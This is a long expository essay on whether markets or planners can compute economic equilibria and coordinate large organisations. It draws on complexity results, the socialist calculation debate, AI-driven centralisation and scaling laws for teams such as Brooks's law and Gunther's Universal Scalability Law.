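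Léon Walras, who founded general equilibrium theory, suggested in 1874 how a market might find these prices. Each seller raises the price of a good that is running short and lowers the price of one that is piling up. Scarf showed that this process can cycle forever.

In the simplest version of Scarf's example, a baker owns one unit of bread and wants bread and butter in equal amounts. A dairy farmer owns one unit of butter and wants butter and jam. A jam maker owns one unit of jam and wants jam and bread. The only equilibrium has all three prices equal. Suppose that bread costs 2 and the others cost 1:

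| | Income | Cost of one unit of each good wanted | Buys of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Dairy farmer | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Jam maker | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

Demand for bread is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, which equals the supply, so the price of bread does not move, even though it is the only price that is wrong. Butter is short by a sixth of a unit and jam is in surplus by a sixth, so the price of butter rises and the price of jam falls. By the time the price of bread starts to fall, butter is overpriced, and later jam will be. If prices adjust continuously, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely, and *Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, 2025) notes that they spiral away from it if they adjust in steps.

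Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later argued that if each price responds only to its own history and to the past shortages and surpluses of its own good, no process reaches equilibrium in polynomial time in every competitive economy. Stephen Smale's method does converge to equilibrium in Scarf's example, but it uses information about how the demand for each good reacts to every price. According to *The Dynamics of Pure Market Exchange*, Donald Saari and others found that a process that guarantees stability needs nearly all of this information, which for a million goods is about a trillion numbers.

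Goktas and colleagues found a process that avoids the circling and needs much less. Each seller tries a new price, observes the demand at everyone's trial prices, and then adjusts the original price based on that demand. They proved that this process reaches the equilibrium of Scarf's economy in polynomial time. They also ran it on simulated economies with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods, and it converged in all of them, including those where people want goods in fixed proportions, for which finding equilibrium prices is PPAD-complete in general.

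The general guarantee depends on demand not changing too sharply along the path the prices take, which is hard to check in advance. The researchers also had to search for a suitable step size first. The slow cases had constant values per unit, even though such cases are easy in theory. A problem's complexity class seems a poor guide to how long a particular economy takes to settle.

### Are real economies easy cases?

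Kalai similarly argues that games designed to defeat an algorithm are unlikely to turn up in real life. Researchers have found methods that do well on test problems without any guarantee, and fast methods for many restricted classes of games. In one such class, each player cares how many others choose an option but not who they are, which is a reasonable description of traffic jams and many markets. A computer can find approximate equilibria for these games efficiently.

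Simulations don't refute Jain's conditional claim, although they are sometimes offered as a reply to it. When simulated agents reach an equilibrium, the computer running the simulation has found it too. *The Complexity of Coordination*, for instance, reports that simple agents reach equilibrium in reasonable time on a network in which a few agents have very many links, which is evidence that some cases are easy.

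There is also some evidence that markets create hard cases for their participants. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues ran laboratory markets with money and three goods that people could buy only in whole units. This restriction makes choosing the best bundle within a budget NP-hard in general. Prices moved towards levels that made the choice hardest. The researchers suggest that this may help the market settle, because people with identical tastes put different amounts of effort into the choice and so demand different things. A computer could easily solve the problem with three goods, so the experiment is more about human effort than about how computing time grows with the size of the problem.

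No one has measured whether a national economy is an easy case, and doing so would be hard because it would require knowing people's preferences for millions of goods. The simulated economies are encouraging, but they are much smaller than real ones and their designers generated the preferences.

The other possibility is that economies are never in equilibrium. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any rule of adjustment that meets a few minimal conditions, there are games in which play never settles into the Nash equilibria. The paper concludes that Nash equilibrium is an incomplete description of how players behave in the long run. If the same is true of prices, it is wrong to assume that markets find the equilibrium, and we need another account of what they do.

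### Trading in pairs

Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, offers one. Instead of an auctioneer who announces prices to everybody, people meet in pairs or small temporary groups:

1. Two people compare how much of one good each would give up for a unit of another.
2. If their rates differ, they trade at a rate in between, which makes both better off.
3. They part and meet others.
4. Trading stops when no meeting produces a gain.

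The process cannot cycle as Scarf's prices do, because every trade makes someone better off and no one worse off. It is also fast by the standards of complexity theory. In the earlier version of Axtell's paper, the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of people times the square of the number of goods. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* gives the time to get within ε of an equilibrium as proportional to n² log(1/ε), where n is the number of goods.

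The outcome differs from the textbook equilibrium, though, and it depends on who meets whom first. Suppose a seller values a coat at 2, Ben values it at 5 and Carla values it at 8, and any two people who trade split the difference. If the seller meets Carla first, she buys the coat for 5. If the seller meets Ben first, Ben buys it for 3.50 and later sells it to Carla for 6.50. Either way, the coat ends up with Carla, who values it most. But in the second case it sells at two prices, Ben makes 3, and the seller gets less than any equilibrium price. The seller and Carla would both have done better by dealing directly. Axtell finds the same features in the general model, where prices vary between trades, trading itself redistributes wealth, and some groups could have done better on their own.

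Pairwise trading is fast partly because it solves an easier problem than the Arrow-Debreu one. It only has to find *some* allocation from which nobody can gain without someone else losing, which economists call Pareto optimal. For all of the preferences in the table above, this is a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly. The Arrow-Debreu problem is harder because it also requires that, at a single set of prices, each person's spending equals the value of what they started with.

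The model also has weaknesses. Polynomial growth can still mean a huge number of trades. If the constant factor were around one, an economy with a million goods would require about a trillion trades per person. Real people avoid this by using shops, money and posted prices, and by ignoring most goods. Ghosal and Porter object that Axtell assumes a great deal of information within each bargaining group. Trading in pairs can also stop before all the possible gains are made. In the bread, butter and jam economy, no two people have a swap that makes both better off, since the dairy farmer has no use for bread. They need a three-way deal, or someone willing to accept a good in order to pass it on. Even so, Maroulis and Reiter's *Stable processes of exchange* (2008) found that simulated traders reached Pareto optimal outcomes with high probability in the cases it studied, including Scarf's example.

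### How much people have to tell one another

Traders also have to communicate. In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, and then Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, asked how many numbers a group must exchange to confirm that an allocation is efficient. With A people and N goods, a list of relative prices and everyone's trades takes A × (N − 1) numbers. Each person checks only whether they would choose their own trade at those prices, without describing their preferences. The three economists proved that if preferences and production are convex, no other procedure that always picks out an efficient allocation can use fewer numbers.

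Rust cites the theorem as a parallel to the conjecture that decentralised systems compute efficiently. The parallel is limited because the theorem covers only how many numbers are needed to check the right prices once someone has proposed them, while the PPAD results apply to finding those prices.

The saving also depends on convexity. Suppose two hauliers are bidding for an outbound delivery run and a return run. The first needs both runs and values the pair at 3. The second can use either run but not both, and values each at 2. The best allocation gives the pair to the first haulier. To keep the second from buying, each run must cost at least 2, but then the pair costs at least 4 and the first will not buy it. So no prices for the individual runs produce the best allocation. As with the loom and the steel mill, the problem is that half of the pair is not worth half as much as the whole.

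One could instead put a price on every bundle, but the number of bundles grows exponentially with the number of items. *Properties of bundle valuations in carrier collaboration* describes a type of auction in which bidders report a value for every combination, so with 20 items each bidder has to submit 1,048,576 values. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that if bidders may value bundles in any way, every procedure guaranteed to find the best allocation needs, in the worst case, an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. A faster computer would not help, because the bottleneck is the bidders' messages. Bidders who care about only a few combinations can describe their values briefly, so, as with the PPAD results, the practical difficulty depends largely on how close real cases come to the worst case.

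### Markets, planning or equilibrium?

Complexity arguments weaken equilibrium as a description of real economies more than they weaken the other two. The existence theorem does not show that an economy reaches equilibrium, so an economist who assumes that prices are at equilibrium needs some other reason to think so, such as evidence that most goods in that economy are substitutes for one another.

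The results are less damaging to markets themselves. They weaken one familiar defence of markets, that they are efficient because competitive equilibrium is efficient. But trade can remove much waste without ever reaching a common set of prices, as Axtell's model shows. The gains won't necessarily go to the people who would have received them in equilibrium, though.

These results are a problem for some methods of planning but not others. Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a planning board should set prices by trial and error, raising them where there were shortages. The board would be carrying out Walras's process, so its prices could go round in a circle, as they do in Scarf's example. Lange later said that a computer would solve the equations in under a second, which for the hard kinds of market assumes that the case at hand is an easy one. But a planner who maximises one weighted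 sum, as Kantorovich did, only has to solve a linear program, which is not hard in the way that finding equilibrium prices is. Even a planner who cares about individual preferences can weight people's utilities, solve a convex problem and read off the prices, provided that the state then hands out enough money for everyone to afford their share. This computation is easier than finding the market's own equilibrium, but the planner first has to know what everybody wants.

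## Would enough computing power solve the knowledge problem?

Every calculation so far has started from data already collected, such as how much wool there is, how long a coat takes to make, and what people would pay for one. The best-known critics of central planning thought that the main difficulty was getting these data, and that some of them would not exist without markets. If they were right, a planner with unlimited computing power would still lack the data it needs.

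### Prices for things nobody sells

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a state that owns every mine, factory and machine. People can still trade consumer goods. If people swap one cigar for five cigarettes, the officials who run the tobacco factories learn something about what people want. But nobody buys or sells blast furnaces, because the state owns everything used in production, so blast furnaces have no price.

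Mises's main example is a new railway. The line would make it cheaper to move goods, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. Deciding whether to build it requires comparing what it would save with what it would use up, and nobody can add tonnes of iron to hours of work without a common unit, which in a market economy is money. Mises thought a state could build the line anyway, but it would be guessing, and would not know even afterwards whether the line had been worth it. Trade between state enterprises would not help, in his view, because a coal trust and an iron trust cannot arrive at a real price unless each owns what it sells. He made exceptions for a household small enough for one person to oversee and for an economy in which nothing ever changes.

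Kantorovich's method, which came 19 years later, removes part of this objection. The workshop's shadow prices put wool and labour in the same unit, although nobody had traded either. Mises allowed that a state might value a machine by working out how much worse off people would be without it, which is what a shadow price measures. He denied that the state could express all such values in one unit, but linear programming does this. The railway is a harder case because of its fixed costs, though market prices do not reliably settle that kind of choice either. Shadow prices are accurate only if the data behind them are, so the planner still needs a way to get accurate data.

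### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that economists had been solving the wrong problem. He accepted that finding the best plan is a matter of logic for someone with all the relevant information, but he thought nobody has all of it. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows that a machine is standing idle or that a colleague's skill is going to waste.

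Such knowledge is hard to pass on to a central office. People reporting to it have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for a decision. Some of the knowledge is skill that people would struggle to put into words, which later writers call tacit knowledge. It also goes out of date. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver. A plan made last month could not have included that change of supplier.

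Hayek's answer was to leave decisions to the person on the spot and let prices convey what that person needs to know about the rest of the economy. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and thousands of users cut back without knowing why it rose. Makers of substitutes and their suppliers expand production.

Hayek admitted that these adjustments are never perfect. The price also leaves out things a buyer would like to know. A factory deciding whether to retool for aluminium, for example, needs to know whether the tin shortage will last a month or a decade. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* calls the conditions under which prices convey everything people need to know "so extreme as to be absurd". Hayek also did not estimate how much of an economy's useful knowledge is local, so his essay gives a reason to expect losses from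 central planning but does not show how large they would be.

### Lange's two answers

Oskar Lange's first answer, from the late 1930s, was that "price" has two meanings. It can mean the rate at which people exchange goods in a market, or the terms on which alternatives are available, and Lange thought only the second mattered for calculation. Under his trial-and-error scheme, managers would take the planning board's prices as fixed, choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and expand output until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. This is a better reply to Hayek than it may seem, because managers use their local knowledge themselves without having to send it to the board.

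*Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) defends planning but points out a problem with Lange's scheme. While the board's price for steel is too low, managers will ask for more steel than exists. A market gives the steel to whoever pays most, but under Lange's scheme it is unclear who goes without, and each factory that does may leave its customers short too. Hayek doubted that a board could change prices as fast as traders do. He also asked who would check the managers. To confirm that a manager had picked the cheapest method, an inspector would have to work out the cost of every method the manager had rejected.

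Nearly thirty years later, Lange proposed using a computer instead, and by then he regarded the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. A computer can try thousands of prices without disrupting any real factory. But in his first scheme consumers and managers responded to actual prices, whereas the computer needs a formula for how everyone would respond to prices that nobody has ever charged. Cottrell and Cockshott agree with Mises that no planner could have such formulas for all consumers. Lange expected shops to keep selling consumer goods in a real market, which would test the computer's forecasts. The economist Don Lavoie, whose 1985 history of the debate took the critics' side, thought the number of equations had always been a distraction, because the planners could not write the equations down in the first place.

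### What should the plan maximise?

In the workshop, a coat was worth 8 and a blanket 6. A national planner needs values like these for millions of goods. A firm can maximise profit, but a planner cannot do the same for the whole economy, because the planner sets the prices that determine profit. Kantorovich avoided the problem by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, say three nappies to every towel, and maximising the number of sets, but someone still has to choose the proportions.

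*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* considers who might do so. Voters could not compare plans with millions of entries. They could vote on summaries, but officials would then have to fill in the details, and choosing between warm coats and light ones affects whose wishes count as much as anything in the summary does. A dictator would do no better, since no single person has real preferences about 12 million products. And people who agreed on a plan might still dislike the results, so planners would have to keep checking what sells and what doesn't.

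Markets also weight people's wishes by how much they can and will pay, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's hunger. The advantage of markets is that nobody has to write down the millions of weights.

Better computers would help with part of the knowledge problem. A shop's software can already estimate from past purchases how many blankets a customer would give up for a coat, though it does worse with unusual tastes. But no amount of sales data or computing power can settle how much one person's coat should count against another person's blanket, because that is a political question.

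### When people misreport

People also lie to planners. Suppose the workshop's manager, who will be in trouble if the workshop misses its target, reports 60 hours of labour instead of 75. The computer correctly finds the best plan for 60 hours, which is 14 coats and 18 blankets, worth 220 instead of 250. The manager has 15 spare hours, and the economy loses 30, or 2 for each hidden hour, which is the shadow price of labour.

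Planners can allow for honest mistakes, which tend to cancel out if they are unbiased, but deliberate understatement by managers does not. Shalizi sees "no good mathematical way of dealing with this", which is a little too strong. Economists have since designed payment schemes under which managers earn the most by telling the truth, though the planner generally has to let them keep part of the gain. Cameras and sensors would also help, but they record what a workshop did, not what it could have done.

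Mises thought the problem with managers was more fundamental, because people look after capital properly only when they stand to gain or lose by it. Cottrell and Cockshott reply that reputation can be enough of an incentive, and note that Mises and Hayek did not need the prospect of a fortune to do their best work defending capitalism.

### Planning in hours of work

Cottrell and Cockshott's scheme values products in labour time. A computer adds up the hours that go into each product, including the hours spent on its materials and on training the workers. Shops sell consumer goods at whatever prices match demand to the available stock, and planners make more of the goods whose prices are high relative to their labour cost. The planners can therefore respond to what people buy without knowing demand in advance. Factories decide who does which job. A separate budget, run by two or more rival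 agencies, pays for experiments with new products and methods.

Mises had already objected that accounting in labour time ignores the scarcity of materials. In the workshop, the new type of coat uses a kilo more wool than the old and an hour less labour. If producing a kilo of wool takes an hour of labour, both coats contain the same amount of labour and the accounts value them equally, although the new one is cheaper at the shadow prices. Cottrell and Cockshott accept that natural resources are a problem for their method. They would charge the users of an exhaustible material for research into substitutes and leave some decisions to public debate.

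Moreno-Casas, Espinosa and Wang (2022), in *The political economy of complexity*, reply to this programme, which its supporters now call cyber-communism and combine with big data and machine learning. They raise four problems:

- **Self-reference.** The planner is part of the economy, so a complete model of the economy would have to contain the planner's model of it. They rely on a claim from Hayek's 1952 theory of the mind, that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects.
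- **Noncomputability.** No general procedure finds the equilibrium of an economy.
- **Reflexivity.** People react to the plan, which changes what the planner was trying to predict.
- **Adaptation.** A centrally planned economy adjusts less well than one in which institutions evolve.

The self-reference argument rules out a complete model, but a planner does not need one. An accountant can keep useful books for a firm even though they include the accountant's own salary. Noncomputability matters only if the planner wants the textbook equilibrium. Cottrell and Cockshott agree that this is unattainable and aim instead for a broad range of acceptable outcomes. Reflexivity and adaptation are more serious objections, but they concern how well and how fast planning works, so they need evidence that a computability theorem does not supply. Moreno-Casas and colleagues acknowledge that complexity theory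 does not by itself rule out planning, and that some of its leading figures have favoured small interventions.

### AI and the person on the spot

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that advanced AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and because it lets the head office process much more data.

Their model is about who should own what. A café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. All three can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Managers try harder if they would have something to fall back on when a deal with headquarters fails, and a manager who owns the café has more to fall back on. Central ownership, on the other hand, lets headquarters run the cafés together. Two numbers decide between them:

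- λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters runs both cafés than when it works with that manager's café alone.
- α is the share of the single-café yield that the manager could get without headquarters.

Central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. With α at 0.2, coordination has to raise the yield by more than 60 per cent to meet this condition. But if the managers' knowledge cannot be separated from them, headquarters cannot use one café's ovens without that café's manager, so the gain from coordination no longer affects its bargaining with each manager. Local ownership is then always better, which is Hayek's conclusion. Once AI has made the knowledge transferable, the condition on λ and α applies again.

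Processing capacity comes in when there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them. The condition is then

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all of them. But the model takes K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, as given, so it can't be used to work out how much computing power raising K would take. If the work of coordinating K cafés grows as K², a hundred times the computing power increases K only tenfold.

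The early evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third. This all happened before modern AI, and computers were surely not the only cause of the decline.

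It is also evidence about firms that buy and sell in markets. Walmart knows what a lorry costs because other companies bid for lorries. In 1920, Mises similarly thought that nationalised industries could function because they could copy prices and methods from the private firms around them. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb also doubts that conclusions about command economies follow from this model.

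Goldfarb's main objection is that knowledge can also flow outwards, from the centre to local managers. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, sits at headquarters. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a parent company, and in one experiment that Goldfarb cites, individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a lot. In their own model, however, AI that helps managers to work alone raises α, and if α goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for two cafés rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI raises λ and K by more than it raises α.

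AI may also leave part of Hayek's problem unsolved. cpwalker argues in *Context Engineering* that the hard part is deciding what an AI needs to know. Someone has to realise that a half-empty steamer could matter before anyone enters it into a database.

### Planning an economy that has computers too

Even if a planner had good data, the people in the plan would have computers of their own. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who credits the idea to Lavoie, bases an argument on this in Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018):

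1. Firms and individuals use AI to make decisions.
2. A planning AI has to take those decisions into account.
3. No AI will be far ahead of all the others.
4. So as computing power grows, the economy becomes harder to plan.

Tabarrok grants that the computers of 2018 might have been able to run a small economy of 1800, but he concludes that no AI will ever "perfectly organize" a modern one.

A planner who had to simulate a thousand firms, each with a computer as fast as the planner's, would need a thousand hours to simulate one hour of their calculations. If every computer became a million times faster, the firms would do a million times more calculating, and simulating an hour of it would still take a thousand hours. Only the ratio between the planner's computing power and everyone else's matters. The argument therefore fails if the planner controls most of the computing power, as a state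 that owned the data centres might.

The argument also fails if the planner can manage with a rough forecast. One reader of Marginal Revolution commented that you don't have to be as clever as a friend to guess what they would like for lunch. Another gave a case where rough forecasts go wrong. Suppose firms can make a part from copper or silver, and copper is better by an amount too small for the planner to detect. The planner expects half the firms to ask for each metal, but they all ask for copper. When the planner rations copper, they all ask for silver. The first reader answered that a central planner could assign each firm a metal, which would waste a little copper but still be workable.

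Much depends, then, on whether the firms' AI systems serve the planner or the firms' managers. If they follow the planner's instructions and report honestly, the planner does not need to predict them, and they can do part of the planning themselves. If they work for managers who gain by hiding spare capacity, the firms may get better at concealing it as fast as the planner gets better at detecting it. Tabarrok's third premise matters most in this second case.

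The argument also depends heavily on the word "perfectly". Markets don't organise an economy perfectly either, and a planner would only need to match them. By that standard, a planner whose computers keep pace with everyone else's is no worse off than before. The argument therefore gives reason to think that faster computers alone will not make planning easier, but not that planning will get harder as AI improves.

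## How fast does the cost of coordination grow with the number of agents?

People in both planned and market economies spend part of their time holding meetings, waiting for replies and fixing mistakes caused by conflicting assumptions. A familiar complexity argument starts from this time spent on coordination. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 1,000 people form 499,500. If every pair has to talk, the amount of talking grows roughly as the square of the group's size, while the available labor grows only in proportion to it.

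Suppose everyone works a 40-hour week and has to spend ten minutes of it talking with each colleague. In a group of 31, these conversations take five hours of each person's week. The group's total time for other work peaks at about 120 people, and at 241 people the conversations fill the whole week.

### Adding people to a late project

*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) applied this argument to software. Fred Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that had more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. Each newcomer takes about the same effort to train, so total training effort grows linearly with the number of newcomers. But if each part of the job has to be coordinated with every other part, communication grows with the number of pairs, and faster still if people have to meet in threes and fours. The conclusion, "Adding manpower to a late software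 project makes it later," is now called Brooks's law.

In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a job that should take 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, which leaves two months for the remaining 9 person-months of work. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so five people have 7 person-months of work left to do in the last month.

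That is 1.4 months of work, so the larger team would still finish before the original three, who would have needed until the end of the fifth month. Brooks concludes that the project is just as late as before, because dividing the job five ways wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. That conclusion requires the waste and extra testing to take up about 3 person-months, but Brooks gives no figure for them.

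The example also doesn't depend on the number of pairs. Training people and dividing up the work again take time only once, and a project can make up that time if it adds people early enough. In *How Mythical Is the Man-Month?*, written twenty years later, Brooks describes two studies that support this. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick modelled a medium-sized project and found that adding people always made it more expensive but did not always delay it. Stutzke left the extra communication out of his model because he thought it was minor, and tested the model on a project that had doubled its staff after a delay and still met its original deadline. Brooks kept the law as a rule of thumb. McConnell (1999) had often repeated it but no longer believed it, and according to an article in Communications of the ACM, it applies only when managers add people without reorganising the work.

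There is better evidence that interaction lowers productivity. Joel Aron of IBM studied nine large systems and found that programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year where there were very few interactions, 5,000 where there were some and 1,500 where there were many. But Aron compared kinds of system rather than team sizes, and a program with many interacting parts is probably harder to write even for one person. Brooks cites figures showing that programmers working alone took less than a quarter of the time to write a program half as long.

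Large teams can also be worth the extra coordination. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. Brooks calculated that ten excellent programmers would have needed ten years to do the same work, even on the generous assumptions that each was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer and that needing less communication made the team another seven times faster.

### What a tree saves and what it loses

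Most groups do not need every pair to talk. Only n − 1 links are needed for a message to get from anyone to anyone else in a group of n people, as in the tree of an organisation chart. If every manager has ten subordinates, the person at the top is one level above 10 people, two levels above 100 and three levels above 1,000. The number of levels grows as log n, so a tenfold increase in staff adds one level.

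A tree slows communication. A question from a worker in one branch to a worker in another may have to climb three levels and come down three, which is six steps instead of one. Detail is also lost on the way up. Suppose each of the 1,000 workers writes a page, and every manager condenses ten pages into one before passing it up. The person at the top then reads ten pages instead of a thousand, and those ten probably leave out details like Hayek's idle machine.

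Brooks thought a tree-shaped org chart was a poor match for how people on a project need to communicate, which is why companies add committees and task forces that cut across it. At the other extreme, the OS/360 project gave every programmer a copy of all its documents. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, with about 150 pages of changes to file each day. If each of n people writes a page a day and everyone reads everything, the total reading grows as n², even without meetings.

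### When links can be cut cheaply

Removing a link does little harm if the people at either end have little to tell each other. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example is a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach the same temperature within hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out.

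In the short run, each room in such a system behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. If a company's departments are like these rooms, managers can send summaries upward without losing much that other departments need.

Splitting a problem into parts that can be solved separately can greatly reduce the work. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs only about 500 attempts. The work then grows in proportion to the number of dials instead of exponentially.

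A nearly decomposable task can also be organized with more links than a bare tree has. Suppose 1,000 people are split into groups of ten, and everyone in a group talks to everyone else in it. The 100 group leaders form ten groups of the same kind, and the leaders of those ten groups form one more. Each of the 111 groups has 45 pairs, so there are 4,995 links in total, a hundredth of the number needed to connect every pair of people. For a fixed group size g, the total is g(n − 1)/2, which grows linearly with n.

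Simon accepted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but thought that most systems in nature and society are. People can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how many others they can work with closely. In an economy, the price of a good depends mainly on a few other goods and on a few totals, such as the general price level. Simon made an exception for consumers, whose spending affects most industries at once. Labour, which Shalizi raises, is a similar exception because every industry needs it.

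Engineers can sometimes redesign a task so that its parts depend less on each other. David Parnas proposed that programmers should see only how their part connects to the others, not how the others work inside. In 1975 Brooks called relying on this a "recipe for disaster", because it required perfect descriptions of the connections. By 1995 he had decided that Parnas was right. Changing an organisation chart does not by itself reduce dependence between parts of a task. If two departments depend on each other's work, separating them on the chart only means that they discover conflicts later.

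### Three formulas for a growing team

Computer engineers face the same trade-off when they add processors to a machine. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) compares three formulas for it.

Amdahl's law, from 1967, is about a job of fixed size. Suppose a job takes one person an hour to plan and 19 hours to carry out, and only the carrying out can be shared. Nineteen people would finish in two hours, ten times as fast as one person. No number of people could finish in less than one hour. If a is the share of the job that cannot be divided, here 0.05, then N agents work faster than one by a factor of

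N / (1 + a(N − 1)).

As N grows, this approaches 1/a, which is 20 in the example.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors take on bigger jobs. Suppose the team always works for 20 hours, one on planning and 19 on carrying out the plan. Two hundred people could then finish a job that would take one person 1 + 19 × 200 = 3,801 hours, about 190 times what one person does in 20 hours. In general, N people who spend a share a of their time on planning do a + (1 − a)N times as much as one person, which grows without limit as people are added. This formula assumes that a bigger job takes no longer to plan, and Gunther notes that linear growth has been difficult to achieve in practice. Amdahl's law suits a late project, where the job is fixed, while Gustafson's formula is closer to describing an economy that produces more as it grows.

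In neither formula can an extra agent do harm. Gunther's own formula, the Universal Scalability Law, allows for it:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)).

C(N) is the output of N agents divided by the output of one. Gunther explains in *How to Quantify Scalability* that a measures the slowdown from queueing for something shared, and b measures the slowdown from pairs of agents exchanging data to keep their information consistent. For example, two servers selling seats on the same flight must not sell the same seat. As the team grows, each agent has a smaller share of the job but more colleagues to exchange data with, so output peaks when N is the square root of (1 − a)/b.

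With a = 0.05 and b = 0.0001, the peak is at about 97 agents, who produce about 14 times as much as one.

| Agents | Job grows with the team (Gustafson) | Fixed job, b = 0 (Amdahl) | b = 0.0001 (Gunther) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 47.6 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| 97 | 92.2 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 190 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 19.6 | 6.6 |

When b is zero, output levels off just below 20. When b is even slightly above zero, output eventually falls, and 200 agents produce slightly less than 50 agents do. A manager who had to pay the agents would stop adding them long before output peaks, because the last 47 agents before the peak together add less than one agent's output.

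Gunther calls the law universal because its form does not depend on how the machine is built. The machine's design affects only the values of a and b, which engineers estimate by measuring output at several sizes. Extrapolating beyond those sizes is risky because it assumes that a large team communicates in the same way as a small one. Taken literally, the formula implies that 10,000 agents would produce less than one agent alone.

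If the agents instead merge their updates two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, and send the result back the same way, they need about 2 log₂N rounds of messages rather than N − 1. If each round takes as long as before, output peaks at about 3,300 agents instead of 97, and 1,000 agents produce 18.9 times one agent's output instead of 6.6. The calculation assumes that a merged update takes no longer to read than a single one, so it holds only if the agents can summarise updates without losing important information.

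Gunther compares the b term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. Colyer, in *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations*, advises leaders of growing companies to involve as few people as possible in each decision, which amounts to lowering b in the formula.

### Why the economy is not one big firm

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why, if managers can coordinate production, a single firm doesn't run the whole economy. He answered that both markets and managers are costly to use. Buying from outsiders means finding out prices and negotiating contracts. Doing the work inside the firm takes up managers' attention, and they make more mistakes as the firm grows. A firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market. Coase noted that because inventions like the telephone cut both kinds of cost, they could make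 firms larger or smaller.

Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that management costs rise with size because instructions lose some of their effect at each level, and these losses compound. Suppose 90 per cent of the effect survives each level, every manager has ten subordinates, everyone earns the same wage, and a worker under perfect control would produce goods worth 1.6 times that wage.

| Workers | Managers | Share of effect that survives | Value of output, in wages | Surplus, in wages |
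|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 81% | 130 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 73% | 1,166 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 66% | 10,498 | −613 |

In the last step, total output rises almost ninefold but the wage bill rises tenfold, so the larger firm can produce more but cannot cover its wages. Splitting the same workforce into ten firms of 1,000 workers each would give a combined surplus of about 550 wages, minus what the firms spend on dealing with one another. The limit therefore applies to the size of a single firm, and the economy can still grow by adding firms. Williamson later argued that a company can also reduce the losses by splitting into largely autonomous divisions.

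A large company could in principle leave its parts alone except when interfering would help, and so never do worse than the same parts would as separate firms. Williamson argued that this fails in practice because headquarters cannot credibly promise to interfere only when it helps, and because managers who do not own their division have weaker reasons to look after it.

In the early 1990s Roy Radner modeled delay in hierarchies where each manager can add only one number to a running total at a time. The fastest possible hierarchy, however many managers it has, adds up n numbers in a time that grows as log n, so about 10 steps for 1,000 numbers and 20 for a million. The delay grows slowly, but it still matters when conditions change quickly, because a larger firm has to act on older data or on a smaller share of its data.

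In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass only the rest up to specialist managers. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves 95 per cent of them, and each unsolved problem takes a manager a fifth of a day. One manager can then serve 100 workers. As the firm grows, the management time needed per worker stays the same, provided that the problems don't become more unusual. If communication becomes easier, workers can learn less and ask more, and each manager can serve more of them.

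### Can a hierarchy outdo the person at the top?

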